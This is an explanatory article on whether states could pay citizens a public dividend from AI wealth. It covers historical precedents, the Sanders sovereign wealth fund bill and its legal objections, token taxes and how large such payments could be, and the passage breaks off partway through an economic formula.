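# Paying citizens a public dividend from AI wealth: whether a state could do it and whether it would

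## What a public dividend is and why AI has revived the idea

A public dividend is a regular payment that a state makes to its citizens from the returns on wealth it owns or taxes. The idea is much older than AI, and Alaska has paid a dividend since 1982 from a fund it built with oil money. In 2026 politicians in the United States and Britain proposed something similar for AI. *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands* (McNeal, 2026) describes a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders that would give the public a half share of the largest American AI companies and pay each person about $1,000 at first. In *A Piece of the Machine* (2026), the British MP Liam Byrne called for a National AI Dividend Fund.

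### How it differs from other payments

A public dividend goes to citizens whatever their situation, and its size depends on the returns that fund it. Welfare benefits go to people in particular situations, such as unemployment, disability or low income, and usually stop when that situation changes.

Universal basic income is a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone, which a government could fund from any source, including income tax or borrowing. A public dividend paid regularly to everyone is also a basic income, though perhaps a small one. The two differ in how the amount changes. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, point out that a basic income fixed in money terms would soon become irrelevant in a fast-growing economy, so legislators would have to tie it to output or to the stock of capital. A dividend set as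 a share of returns grows without any such decision, but it also shrinks in a bad year. Growiec et al. also note that no country has yet made a universal basic income permanent.

Under universal basic capital, each citizen personally owns income-producing assets such as shares, whereas under a public dividend the state keeps the assets and pays citizens cash. Growiec and colleagues argue that citizens must not be able to sell or accumulate their holdings, or ownership would concentrate again. With that restriction, citizens would have little more than a right to income, so the two policies are more alike in practice than they sound. The difference probably matters most when a government wants to stop paying, because it can end a dividend by changing a budget rule, but to end universal basic capital it must take assets away from named owners.

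A sovereign wealth fund, a pool of investments owned by a state, does not have to pay individuals anything. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) describes a public automation fund whose yearly distribution has four parts: an unconditional cash dividend for all citizens, transition payments, money for education and training, and an account for services such as health care and pensions. Only the cash dividend is a public dividend. The other parts may benefit citizens as much, but citizens cannot verify them from their bank statements.

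A company that gives shares away is not paying a public dividend either, because the state has no claim in that case. Diamandis (2026), in *You're Going to Own a Piece of AI*, reports that the AI developer Anthropic plans to do this with 5% of its stock.

### From AI wealth to a citizen's account

The state must first gain a claim on AI rents. These are the income from owning AI systems, or the firms behind them, that a state could tax or own a share of. Economists often use "rent" more narrowly. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) uses it only for the return above what an investor needs to invest, which a government can tax without discouraging the investment. The wider sense used here also includes ordinary profit. Public capture is the share of AI rents that the state actually receives, through tax, ownership or any other claim.

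The state can then pay the money out immediately or invest it in a fund. The invested capital is the fund's principal. The fund pays out returns on that principal, and a payout rule sets how much it pays each year and to whom. In the economic model of *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), returning the revenue to households immediately produces the lowest inequality but builds no public saving. Investing it builds a fund and brings more of the automated economy into domestic ownership, but reduces inequality less in the near term.

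The share of AI rents that reaches citizens is the share the state captures multiplied by the fraction of that it pays out. A state that captures a fifth of the rents and pays out a quarter of that passes on a twentieth.

After that, every new government decides whether to continue. It may choose diversion, which means using money meant for citizens' dividends for something else, lawfully or corruptly. The temptation may be greater in a rentier state, which lives mainly on income from a resource and needs little tax from its citizens, because such a government depends less on the people it is supposed to pay. A commitment device is a rule or institution, such as a constitutional clause, that makes a promise hard for later governments to break.

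### Earlier versions of the idea

Athenians debated in 483 BC whether to pay themselves a dividend from the silver mines at Laurium, which had filled the treasury. According to Herodotus, in his *Histories*, each man was to receive ten drachmae, but the statesman Themistocles persuaded the citizens to build two hundred warships instead, for a war with the nearby island of Aegina. Aristotle, in *Athenian Constitution*, puts the surplus at a hundred talents and says Themistocles would not reveal what he wanted the money for. He asked the people to lend one talent to each of the hundred richest Athenians. If the result pleased the city, the state would bear the cost, and otherwise the rich would pay the money back. Each of them built one ship, which made a hundred in total rather than Herodotus's two hundred.

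The figures are doubtful. According to a note in A. D. Godley's translation of Herodotus, ten drachmae for each of 30,000 men comes to only fifty talents, far too little for two hundred ships. But both ancient writers agree that the fleet went on to fight the Persians, and Herodotus credits the war with Aegina with saving Greece, because it forced the Athenians to become seamen. Athens is evidence against treating every diversion of a dividend as theft, because the citizens were openly persuaded to give up the money and the fleet almost certainly served them better than ten drachmae each would have.

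Thomas Paine argued that the share-out was a right in *Agrarian Justice*, a pamphlet he wrote in the winter of 1795–96. He held that the earth in its natural state was the common property of the human race, and that cultivators owned only the value they added to it. Because nobody could separate that improvement from the land itself, landowners held both, and he concluded that each of them owed the community a ground-rent for the unimproved land.

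Paine wanted a national fund to collect this debt when property passed at death, taking a tenth from direct heirs and more from distant ones. It would pay £15 to everyone at the age of 21 and £10 a year to everyone from 50, rich or poor. He estimated that England had a national capital of £1,300 million, of which about a thirtieth, or £43 million, changed hands by death each year. His levy on that would raise £5.67 million, and the payments would cost £5.35 million. By a strict definition, only the £10 a year counts as a regular payment, and the money came from estates rather than returns. His argument that the payment "is not charity but a right" has lasted better than the design of his scheme.

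In the 1930s, economists who wanted publicly owned firms to trade in markets proposed paying out the profits as a social dividend. Oskar Lange, a Polish economist, would have added it to each worker's wage as a percentage, and Lerner (1936), in *A Note on Socialist Economics*, showed why that was a mistake. Suppose a worker in job A produces and earns £2 a week, a worker in job B produces and earns £3, and the dividend doubles their incomes to £4 and £6. If workers are free to move and have stopped moving, they must find B £2 a week more unpleasant than A, yet B yields only £1 more output. If one man moved from B to A and was paid £5, output and his pay would each fall by £1, but he would be £1 better off because avoiding the more unpleasant job is worth £2 to him. The dividend had drawn too many people into the better-paid job. Lerner concluded that a state could distribute the money on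 any basis that did not depend on the wage.

Proposals linking AI to a public dividend predate the current wave of bills. "Moore's Law for Everything", an essay by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2021), proposed an American Equity Fund. Companies above a certain valuation would give the fund shares worth 2.5% of their market value every year, and owners of private land would pay 2.5% of its value in dollars. Every citizen over 18 would receive cash and shares each year, which makes the plan part public dividend and part universal basic capital.

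Altman started from $50 trillion of company value and $30 trillion of land, assumed that both would double within a decade, and subtracted 15% for the effect of the tax. A levy of 2.5% on the remaining $136 trillion gives $3.4 trillion a year, or roughly the $13,500 he promised each of 250 million adults. Each year's levy is paid out in full, so no principal builds up and the payment lasts only as long as the tax does. Altman did want a constitutional amendment to fix the permitted range of the tax, but he was worried that people would keep voting themselves more money, whereas the Athenians had voted themselves less.

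### Why AI raises the question

Altman's premise was that power would shift from labour to capital. Growiec and colleagues have since set out the conditions under which income would follow. In their model, output *Y* comes from physical capital *K* and from cognitive work, which humans (*H*) or AI can supply:

*Y* = *F*(*K*, *G*(*H*, *AI*))

Machines need someone or something to operate them, so capital and cognitive work depend on each other. Wages depend on *G*, the way human and artificial work combine. If AI remains a tool that people use, people stay the scarce input and labour keeps a stable share of income. If AI takes over some essential tasks entirely but not others, workers move into the remaining tasks, where their scarcity raises their pay. Inequality rises, perhaps for a long time, and then falls back. Labour's share falls towards zero only if AI can perform every essential task.

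Even then, nearly all income goes to whoever owns the chips and robots rather than to the owners of AI software, because software can spread across all the available hardware, which leaves hardware as the bottleneck. A state with a claim only on the sale of AI services could see that claim shrink just as it came to need it.

This matters for distribution because, as Growiec and colleagues put it, everyone has exactly one brain, whereas people can accumulate capital without limit and leave it to their children. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. For the United States, Growiec and colleagues give 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for publicly traded stock. If income shifts from wages to shares, more of it will come from stock, the most unequally distributed of the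 three.

Their model also shows why the source of a payment deserves as much attention as the payment. Adding the same sum to every income doesn't change the variance of incomes, but the tax on capital that finances the payment reduces it. Variance doesn't capture how much the money would matter to a family with no other income.

Korinek and Lockwood add that rich countries raise most of their revenue from wages, so AI that replaced workers would shrink the tax base just as more people needed help. They therefore list sovereign wealth funds and universal basic capital among the steps to take beforehand, as insurance, since no one knows how far AI will go. They concede that mass displacement is uncertain, because people may still want some goods and services from other people.

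The evidence so far is thin. Growiec and colleagues cite work by Minniti and others that finds AI development lowers labour's share of income across European regions, but they describe AI's economic effects to date as disappointing outside narrow uses such as coding. Thin evidence weakens the insurance argument less than it would weaken a prediction that wages will fall, because a state that already owned a stake would collect the most if wages fell furthest, and would otherwise still own some ordinary shares.

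### Three grounds for paying

This leaves open why citizens should have a claim on the money, and which citizens should. Advocates offer three reasons: compensation for lost work, a share in common knowledge, and payment for data. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) includes easing the burden of job loss and recognising the human labour and creativity behind AI among the aims of sharing AI profits. The argument from common knowledge applies Paine's argument about land to language and science. Paine himself had extended his argument beyond land when he called personal property "the effect of society", something no one could amass alone on an island.

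Suppose a state has $1,200 to divide among four citizens: a translator who has lost most of her commissions to AI, a novelist who still sells well, a plumber who earns what he always did, and a schoolchild. The training data for AI models included published work by the translator and the novelist, but nothing by the other two. If the dividend is compensation for lost work, the translator gets all $1,200. If it is a share in common knowledge, each person gets $300. If it is payment for data, the translator and the novelist divide the money once somebody has worked out what each text was worth, and the plumber and the child get nothing.

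An equal dividend therefore suits only the argument from common knowledge. McNeal introduces the Sanders bill by complaining that AI companies profit from content that real people produced. That is a reason to pay writers and photographers, but an odd reason to send everybody the same $1,000. An equal dividend works no better as compensation, since the translator who loses a livelihood gets the same $300 as the novelist who loses nothing. Paine avoided this problem because in his account everyone without land had lost the same inheritance, whereas losses from AI will differ from person to person.

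Paying people according to their losses also has a problem, as Lerner's example shows. If the payment depends on a person's current job, it distorts their choice of job. Paying for past losses avoids this, but claimants then have to prove what they lost.

The common knowledge argument gives no reason to pay only citizens, since foreigners also helped to build that knowledge. Likewise, a foreign novelist whose books trained the same model has as good a claim for her data as a novelist at home. A public dividend goes to citizens because states pay their citizens, and none of the three arguments justifies that restriction. Among its citizens, a state can serve more than one ground by splitting the payout, as *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* does with its separate transition payments, but any money paid to the translator for her loss is no longer available for the equal share.

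## How a state could gain a claim on AI wealth

A state needs a source of funds before it can pay a dividend. It can take shares in AI companies by law, accept them as a gift or buy them. It can also charge for the power, land and data that AI companies need, or tax their profits, their owners or their customers. Some of these options would bring in no cash for years.

### Taking shares by law

The most detailed plan is the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), a bill that Sanders introduced in the US Senate in June 2026. It would tax AI companies once and make them pay in shares. It would cover any company with more than $200 million a year in sales from AI data centres, AI hardware such as chips, advanced robotics, or AI models trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. Existing companies would owe the tax 90 days after the bill became law, and newer ones after they crossed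 the threshold.

Sanders took the idea from two American law professors, Bearer-Friend and Polcz, whose *Sharing the Algorithm* (2025) proposed a one-time tax paid in shares. They did not envisage a controlling stake, but Sanders wants half of each company. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* (2026), he argued that stock is far more valuable than a slice of profits and comes with votes the government could use to block harmful decisions.

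A company would pay by creating new shares. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* (2026) gives the example of a company with 100 shares, which would have to issue 100 new ones to the Treasury rather than hand over 50 existing ones. An investor who owned ten shares would still own ten, but her stake would fall from 10% to 5%. This is called dilution, and it means that nobody has to pay cash. The bill overrides any conflicting company rule, and a company that paid too little would owe 60% instead of 50%. Large customers would have to report what they buy from AI companies above a threshold, which the official summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) puts at $25 million.

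Sanders calls this a one-time tax, but the bill also applies it to every later issue of shares, including shares that employees receive as pay. Suppose a company is worth $200 million after the first transfer and then raises $20 million from a new investor. For every share it sells, it must give the Treasury another one free. The company is now worth $220 million and the Treasury still owns half, so its stake has grown from $100 million to $110 million. The new investor has $20 million in shares, and the original owners have $90 million, which is $10 million less than before. The Treasury's stake therefore grows by half of whatever a company raises by selling shares, at the expense of the existing owners. A company could avoid this by borrowing, but that is risky for a young company without profits.

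Google and Microsoft would find this harder because they sell much besides AI. The bill gives such companies 90 days to split off the AI business completely, with no shared directors, loans, shareholdings or joint ventures. That is very short for a break-up of that size. The tax falls due at the deadline even if the split is unfinished, and the bill does not specify what the Treasury would then take half of.

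A less disruptive method would keep the company intact and give the state shares in an AI subsidiary. Bearer-Friend and Polcz considered this but noted that the parent company could manipulate the subsidiary's value, because no outside investors would hold shares alongside the state. The parent might, for instance, overcharge the subsidiary for using its data centres.

The Treasury can take half of a company's shares without knowing what the company is worth, an advantage over a wealth tax in cash. It does need a value later, because the bill sets the yearly payout as a percentage of the fund's market value. For companies without a market price, the Treasury would use the latest transaction, an appraisal or another reasonable method, and revalue at least once a year. The latest transaction may be a small sale to investors with special rights, and may be many months old. If the Treasury set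 the values too high, the payout would be more than the fund could earn.

### The constitutional objections

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to take private property without just compensation. *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, argues that Sanders' plan to seize stock in AI firms would violate this rule because stock is property. It adds that calling the seizure a tax changes nothing, since otherwise a government could take half of anyone's house and call that a tax. In *Loretto v. Teleprompter*, the Supreme Court ruled that the government had taken property when it made a landlord give up a small piece of roof for a cable box.

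Bearer-Friend and Polcz reply that issuing new shares only dilutes the value of the old ones and does not confiscate them. An investor may still lose half her stake, but courts do sometimes decide cases on such distinctions. They also cite the legal scholar Ari Glogower on how to tell a tax from a taking. A charge looks more like a taking if it falls on one person, targets a particular piece of property or pays for a particular purpose. The Sanders bill taxes a whole class of companies and spends the proceeds on the general public, so in those respects it resembles a tax. But it requires each company to pay in one specific kind of property, its own shares.

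For that reason, Bearer-Friend and Polcz think the biggest hurdle is whether shares are fungible, meaning interchangeable like cash. No court has decided this even for listed shares, and the case for unlisted shares is weaker. In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left* (2026), they rely on a 1929 Supreme Court decision that allowed Maryland to collect a tax in oyster shells because shells were "ordinary articles of commerce". That precedent offers only limited support because shares, unlike oyster shells, can carry voting rights in a business.

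Unlike Maryland, Congress must also divide any "direct tax" among the states by population. Sanders labels his tax an excise, and the rule doesn't apply to excises. But Bearer-Friend and Polcz concede that the tax would probably resemble a property tax in its economic effect. If it counted as a direct tax, dividing it by population would be close to unworkable, because AI companies cluster in a few states.

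The plan would probably fail if a court ruled that acquiring the stake was a taking. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* (2026), estimates that the stake is worth $7 trillion. The government would then owe the owners about that much in compensation, and the public would be no richer.

### Gifts and purchases

A state could gain shares in AI companies through voluntary transfers, which would leave the companies no grounds to sue. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), a set of ideas it described as "intentionally early and exploratory". According to the passage quoted in Gardels's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* (2026), governments and AI companies "should work together to determine how to best seed the Fund". The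 fund would invest in AI companies and in firms that use AI, and "Returns from the Fund could be distributed directly to citizens". The proposal does not oblige companies to contribute or governments to pay anything out. OpenAI's chief executive has since discussed a voluntary transfer of shares with the White House.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz distrust such voluntary deals, which they expect to produce non-voting shares or a revenue-sharing contract in exchange for favours the public never hears about. They add that this administration or the next could undo the contract. A later Congress could also repeal a tax, but it would have to do so in public.

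The Sanders bill lists Anthropic among the companies that support an AI wealth fund, which overstates what Anthropic wrote. *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) collects nine groups of policy ideas from outside researchers, which Anthropic said were not necessarily its own positions. It includes national funds with stakes in AI among the ideas for "fast-moving scenarios" with dramatic job losses. Anthropic went slightly further in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), which sorts its recommendations by how bad unemployment becomes. At 5% unemployment, it recommends letting more people hold state-supported investment accounts and letting those accounts hold stakes in AI companies. It mentions wealth funds and equity sharing only for unprecedented unemployment, as measures that a response "might include".

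If a state waited until AI companies had replaced a large part of the workforce, their shares would already be very expensive and their owners very powerful. A fund started then would come too late to serve as the insurance that Korinek and Lockwood have in mind.

A state can also buy shares. The American government has bought stakes in more than twenty companies during Trump's second term, including the chipmaker Intel, by Bearer-Friend and Polcz's count. In May 2026 the government announced $2 billion of stakes in nine quantum-computing companies, according to Avi-Yonah's *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?* (2026). But the market price of a share already includes the profits that investors expect, so a state that pays it will beat an ordinary return only if AI is more profitable than they expected.

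A state that invests in a company at the start pays little for its shares, but it has to pick the right company. In March 2025 Lee Jae-myung, then South Korea's opposition leader and now its president, imagined a Korean company on the scale of the chipmaker Nvidia with 30% of its shares in public hands. He suggested that a country with such a company might no longer have to rely on taxes.

### The Windfall Clause

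An older proposal is the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford published in 2020. An AI company that signed it would make a binding promise to donate part of its profits if they ever became extremely large compared with world output. A trigger of 1% of world output, for example, would be more than a trillion dollars a year, which no company has ever earned. The proposal's main attraction was that signing costs almost nothing while such profits seem remote.

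The pledge concerned something so remote that companies had little reason to sign it, and no leading AI developer is known to have done so. Such a pledge is also hard to enforce, because a company could book its profits in an affiliate that never signed. Even a signed pledge would not have given any state a claim, since the money was for humanity in general. By 2026 politicians were arguing about shares and taxes instead.

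### Charging for what the state controls

Byrne wants the British state to ask AI companies for a share of the gains in return for something they need. His National AI Dividend Fund would expand Britain's Sovereign AI Fund and collect a share of the profit whenever public money, infrastructure, data or other scarce assets help create private value.

Electricity is his clearest example. Britain has at least 500 data centres, and the energy regulator said in July 2026 that another 315 projects had applied to connect to the grid. Some of these applications are probably speculative or duplicates. Even so, companies as large as Microsoft have received connection dates as late as 2033. An earlier date would be worth a great deal to such a company, and the state could ask for a stake in exchange.

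Companies would agree to these terms, so the fund avoids the takings problem. But its reach is narrower, because a developer can serve British customers from a data centre abroad and owe the fund nothing. Selling places in the queue also delays everyone else waiting for a connection, including factories and housing estates.

Anthropic's 2025 collection includes another British proposal, the AI Bond, from Emma Casey, Emma Rockall and Helena Roy at the Centre for British Progress. It would invest in the companies and infrastructure behind AI and spread the returns across the country, since AI research jobs are concentrating in a few cities such as London. The state would be an investor like any other and would face the same problem of price.

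### Taxing profits and capital

Most states already have a claim on AI rents through the tax on company profits, which is 21% in the United States. Multinational companies are good at avoiding this tax. An AI company's most valuable property is intangible, so the company can transfer ownership to an affiliate in a low-tax country and record the profits there. The tax scholar David Gamage, whose ideas appear in Anthropic's collection, would treat a multinational and its subsidiaries as one company and divide its profits among governments according to where its customers are.

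The state can also tax the owners. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested taxing "relevant companies" or raising capital gains tax if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour. OpenAI's April paper also called for higher capital gains taxes. But investors normally pay this tax only when they sell, so founders who keep their shares can put it off for decades.

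Gamage proposes a low yearly tax on the total value of a business, alongside the tax on its income. A company can use accounting to disguise its profits, and its value is hard to establish, but hiding both at once is difficult. Altman's levy on companies was a wealth tax of this kind, payable in shares.

### Taxing tokens

Some researchers would rather tax the use of AI. Companies charge for many AI models by the token, a unit of text that is often part of a word. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a surcharge on tokens at the point of sale. If the tax were 10%, a company that sold a customer $1 of tokens would owe the government 10 cents.

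To show how far AI could shrink the tax base, they borrow a formula from Korinek and Lockwood for the most that a government can raise by taxing labour:

maximum labour tax revenue / GDP = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

The most a government can raise by taxing labour depends on capital's share of national income and on how strongly the taxable labour base responds to the tax. With an illustrative elasticity of 0.5 for that response, the limit is 46% of GDP if capital receives 40% of income, and 18% if capital receives 80%. Korinek and Lockwood conclude that taxes on consumption should take over from taxes on labour while humans still do most of the consuming. If AI systems came to consume most resources, governments would have to tax the hardware.

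A state would need more than the companies' own records to collect a token tax, because only the developer sees how many tokens a model really produced. Irwin and colleagues describe three ways a developer can cheat: splitting the same text into tokens differently, secretly replacing an expensive model with a cheap one, or misreporting the hidden tokens that a model uses for reasoning. They propose making cloud companies, which run the models, check the reported numbers against their own logs. If that failed, the tax authority would charge a standard rate for the type of model, much as Norway taxes oil at a norm price. As a last resort, auditors would inspect the model from the inside.

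Irwin and colleagues say that only the last-resort method would work today, because nobody has worked out how to do the other two. Companies would also resist this method most, to protect their trade secrets. None of the three reaches a business that downloads an open model and runs it on its own computers. To find such businesses, Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips, which would be a large undertaking just to collect a sales tax.

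A deeper problem with using the tax to share AI rents is that Irwin and colleagues would exempt sales between businesses, to avoid discouraging investment. If a publisher replaced its translators with an AI model, it would pay no token tax because the model is a business expense, even though a dividend is supposed to compensate for this kind of change. A person who uses a chatbot at home would pay if the company passed the tax on in its prices, so citizens would be funding part of their own dividend.

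They also compare their tax with one on computing operations, which would be easier to audit. If a developer halved the operations needed for 1,000 tokens, a tax on operations would raise half as much, while they expect the token tax to raise the same amount. But they define the token tax as a percentage of the price, so its revenue would fall too if competition forced the developer to pass its savings on to customers.

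A country with no AI developers has no shares to take and few AI profits to tax. A token tax on its residents' use of AI may be its only direct claim on AI wealth.

### Whether companies would leave

Critics told The Center Square in 2026 that the Sanders bill would drive AI companies offshore. The bill blocks the simplest way to leave, an inversion, in which a foreign company buys an American one and moves its tax home abroad. The United States would still treat the buyer as American if the American company's former shareholders owned more than half of it. It would also do so if the group's managers stayed mainly in the United States, along with at least a quarter of its staff, pay, assets or income. Neither rule would apply to a group with substantial business in its new home country.

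These rules cannot stop a founder from starting the next company in Toronto. Economists often argue that a surprise levy on existing wealth does little harm to investment, because the investment has already happened, but this holds only if nobody expects another levy. Windfall Trust's *Brief #12* (2026) warns that a government that has taken shares once might do so again, and that investors may leave in advance. Investors would expect further levies under the Sanders bill, because it would tax every new company that grows large enough.

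Bearer-Friend and Polcz accept that their tax would reduce investment, but think AI is lucrative enough to withstand it. They rightly call any forecast speculative. The nearest evidence is indirect. Irwin and colleagues cite work by Akcigit and others which found that tax rates influence where inventors live. Taking half of a company is a much larger charge than the differences in tax rates between rich countries, so the risk is probably serious at 50% and much smaller at 5%.

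A token tax is harder to escape, because a company owes it wherever its customers are. But the country where the company is based might retaliate. When European countries taxed the revenue of digital companies, many of them American, the United States threatened tariffs on any country that refused to repeal its tax. Irwin and colleagues hope that a group of countries acting together could resist such pressure, as the EU did with its privacy law.

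### Revenue while AI companies make losses

Technology companies often lose money for years and turn a profit only once they dominate a market. Bearer-Friend and Polcz give Uber and Amazon as examples. A profits tax yields nothing during the loss-making years and less than usual afterwards, because a company can deduct its earlier losses from later profits. A token tax brings in money from the first sale, though it adds to the losses of a company that cannot raise its prices.

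Shares would give the state a valuable asset immediately, but no cash. Avi-Yonah notes that AI companies typically don't pay dividends, so the government would have to sell shares to raise money, which would shrink its stake. If it began with 50% of a company and sold a twentieth of its holding every year, it would have about 30% after ten years. Under the bill, no payout may require a sale. Bearer-Friend and Polcz first suggested borrowing against the shares, and later wrote that the fund could regularly sell some without losing influence over the companies. That would not stay true for very long if the sales continued. Voting for a dividend at a company that is losing money would not help either, because it would use cash the company needs to keep operating.

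Sanders's office maintains that the companies, not the government, would bear any loss in their value. The Treasury would have paid nothing for its shares, but a fund that owns half of an industry also takes half of any fall in the industry's value, and citizens who had come to count on the payments could receive less.

### Owning a company and regulating it

A government that owns half of a company also writes the rules for it. The security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue in *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that this dual role would make the government go easy on AI companies. If a fund held a large stake in Nvidia, they write, its managers would support chip sales as eagerly as any private investor. They point to Norway, whose wealth fund owns shares in oil companies and has not made them greener.

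Norway's fund is a weak comparison, however. Prospect magazine reports that it owns a little over 2% of all European shares, and an investor with such small holdings cannot dictate to an oil company, whereas an owner of half the company can. The Sanders bill also allows the directors of its fund to put safety and workers' welfare ahead of profit, and protects them from lawsuits if they do.

American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, worries about that freedom because a president's allies could use the seats for political ends. Which of the two dangers matters more would depend on who was in office. The think tank also objects that the fund would own half of every competing company. American law bars anyone from being a director of two competing companies, because the companies might stop competing. The Sanders bill forbids the fund from coordinating its companies, but it gives all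 the fund's directors the same goals. If one AI company won customers from another by cutting its prices, the fund would lose money on both.

A profits tax creates some of the same conflict. According to Avi-Yonah, the economist Dean Baker calls the corporate tax a partnership between the government and the company, and a government that collects 21% of profits also benefits when they grow. Owning shares sharpens the conflict because their price reacts at once. If regulators announced a safety rule that cut the value of AI companies by 10%, a $7 trillion fund would lose $700 billion that day. A tax authority would lose revenue gradually over many years, and few voters would connect the loss to the rule.

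Holding shares without votes, as the state probably would under a voluntary deal, would not solve this problem, because the state would still care about the share price. Investing more widely would help. OpenAI's proposed fund, for example, would also own companies that use AI, which gain when AI becomes cheaper. But Salvaggio (2026) objects in *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial* that such a fund would tie social programmes to the industry's success.

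Schneier and his co-author would separate raising money from gaining influence. They would raise money through taxes, such as one on the energy data centres use, and gain influence by having public institutions build AI models that private companies must compete with. Switzerland has built one, called Apertus, though it does not match the leading commercial models. Avi-Yonah prefers a golden share, which gives a government control rights without requiring a large financial stake. The American government holds one in US Steel. With a golden share in an AI company and a tax on its profits, a government could veto a dangerous product without wiping hundreds of billions of dollars off a fund that belongs to its own voters.

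## How large the dividend would be and whether it would compensate

Three numbers determine how much a fund pays each person in a year:

payment per person = fund value × payout rate ÷ population

The US Senate summary of the Sanders bill describes a $7 trillion fund that would pay out 5% a year. That is $350 billion, or $1,023 for each of about 342 million Americans, so the promise of "more than $1,000" is correct if all the money is paid in cash. But the summary also allows spending on health care, education and housing, and it sets no minimum for cash. If Congress spent half on services, each person would receive about $510.

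Smaller stakes pay much less. If a 50% stake in the companies is worth $7 trillion, a 5% stake is worth $700 billion and pays about $100 a year. A 5% stake in OpenAI alone would have paid about $6 a year at its $852 billion valuation from earlier in 2026.

The Sanders fund would hold about $20,000 for each American. Alaska's fund holds $89 billion, or about $120,000 for each resident, and paid a dividend of $1,000 in 2025. The Sanders fund would have a sixth as much capital per person, so it would have to pay out about six times the share of its wealth each year to match that dividend.

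It would also have to find the cash, since AI companies pay little or nothing in dividends. If the companies paid shareholders an average of 0.5% of their market value each year, a fund that never sold shares would have $35 billion to distribute, or about $100 per person.

If the fund did sell shares to pay the full 5%, the payment would grow only when share prices rose faster than the fund sold its shares. If prices rose 8% a year, the payment would reach about $1,320 after ten years, which may not keep up with inflation. If prices rose 20% a year, the companies would be worth six times as much after ten years, and the payment would be about $3,800.

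### How far the payment could swing

The valuations behind these figures have already changed. Deutscher (2026) reported in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* that OpenAI was worth $1.25 trillion in November. At that valuation, the payment from a 5% stake rises to $9. Combs (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX* that Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. A 50% stake in each company would pay each American about $200 a year, a fifth of what Sanders promises. Most of the rest would have to come from other businesses, such as chipmakers and data centre owners.

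Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Anthropic is now a public company worth more than $1 trillion* that Anthropic's value briefly passed $2 trillion on that first day. A half share would pay $110 a person at $1.5 trillion and $146 at $2 trillion, so the payment would have differed by a third depending on what time that day the Treasury valued the company.

Unlisted companies are even harder to value. In September, investors offered to value OpenAI at $1.2 trillion, while the company thought it was worth $1.5 trillion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation*). If the public owned half the company, the difference would change each American's dividend by $22 a year. The November price came from an $11 billion sale of shares, less than 1% of the company.

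If the whole sector lost half its value, the Sanders payment would fall from $1,023 to $512. A fund can soften such a fall by basing its payout on its average value over several years. With a five-year average, the payment would drop to about $920 in the first year and, if prices stayed down, reach about $510 in the fifth. But in the first year the fund would pay out $315 billion, or 9% of the $3.5 trillion it had left, and it would miss any recovery in the price of the shares it had sold.

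### Compared with a lost salary

A typical full-time worker in the United States earns roughly $60,000 a year. For a translator on that salary, a $1,023 dividend is less than a week's pay. If she has a partner and two children, the family receives about $4,100, which replaces 7% of what she earned.

She may well find another job. If she loses her work at 45 and then earns $40,000 a year, she will have lost $400,000 in earnings by 65. Over the same twenty years, the dividend at its starting level would pay her about $20,000.

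Economists disagree about how far wages would fall, and one theoretical result is more hopeful than it first appears. Restrepo (2025), in *We Wont be Missed*, models an economy in which computers can do all valuable work, given enough computing power, or compute. A worker's wage then settles at or below the cost of the compute needed to replace her:

wage ≤ A × CEU

Here *A* is the value of one unit of compute, and CEU is the number of units needed to reproduce the most compute-intensive work a worker can do. If that compute costs $15,000 a year, no employer will pay her $60,000 for long. Wages stop growing while the economy continues to grow, so labour's share of income falls towards zero.

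Yet in the same model, workers' total earnings are at least as high as they were before AI. To prove this, Restrepo imagines sending 1% of all workers to a zone without AI, where they would earn their old wages. A competitive market already arranges work to maximize output, so the move cannot raise it. Those workers' total wages with AI must therefore be at least as high as their old ones. The proof fails if AI uses up something scarce that people also need for their work, such as land or electricity, and Britain's queue for grid connections suggests that this is a real possibility.

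Total wages can hold up even while workers in some occupations, such as translators, lose their livelihoods. If compute is scarce, AI takes over tasks gradually and workers have time to move to other jobs. If compute is plentiful and the delay is in working out how to automate each task, wages in an occupation can collapse as soon as somebody succeeds. Meanwhile, workers whose tasks are harder to automate may earn more than ever. Paying every worker $1,023 would barely help those whose wages had collapsed, and some of the money would go to workers who don't need it because their wages have temporarily risen.

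### How much AI would have to earn

Paying every American adult $12,000 a year, about a fifth of a typical salary, would cost roughly $3.2 trillion a year, or 11% of GDP in 2024. A fund that paid out 5% a year would have to hold $64 trillion to cover this, nine times as much as the Sanders fund.

Nayebi (2025), in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, takes this transfer as a yardstick and asks how productive AI would have to be to finance it. Some tasks in the model are done by machines and the rest by people. The variable γ measures how productive AI makes the machines' tasks, with 1 standing for automation before AI. The state receives a fraction of the income that goes to automated capital, after costs:

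public revenue ÷ GDP = Θ × (1 − c) × R

Public capture is Θ, the cost of running AI and complying with rules is *c*, and *R* is the share of GDP that automated capital earns. In the model, *R* rises with γ:

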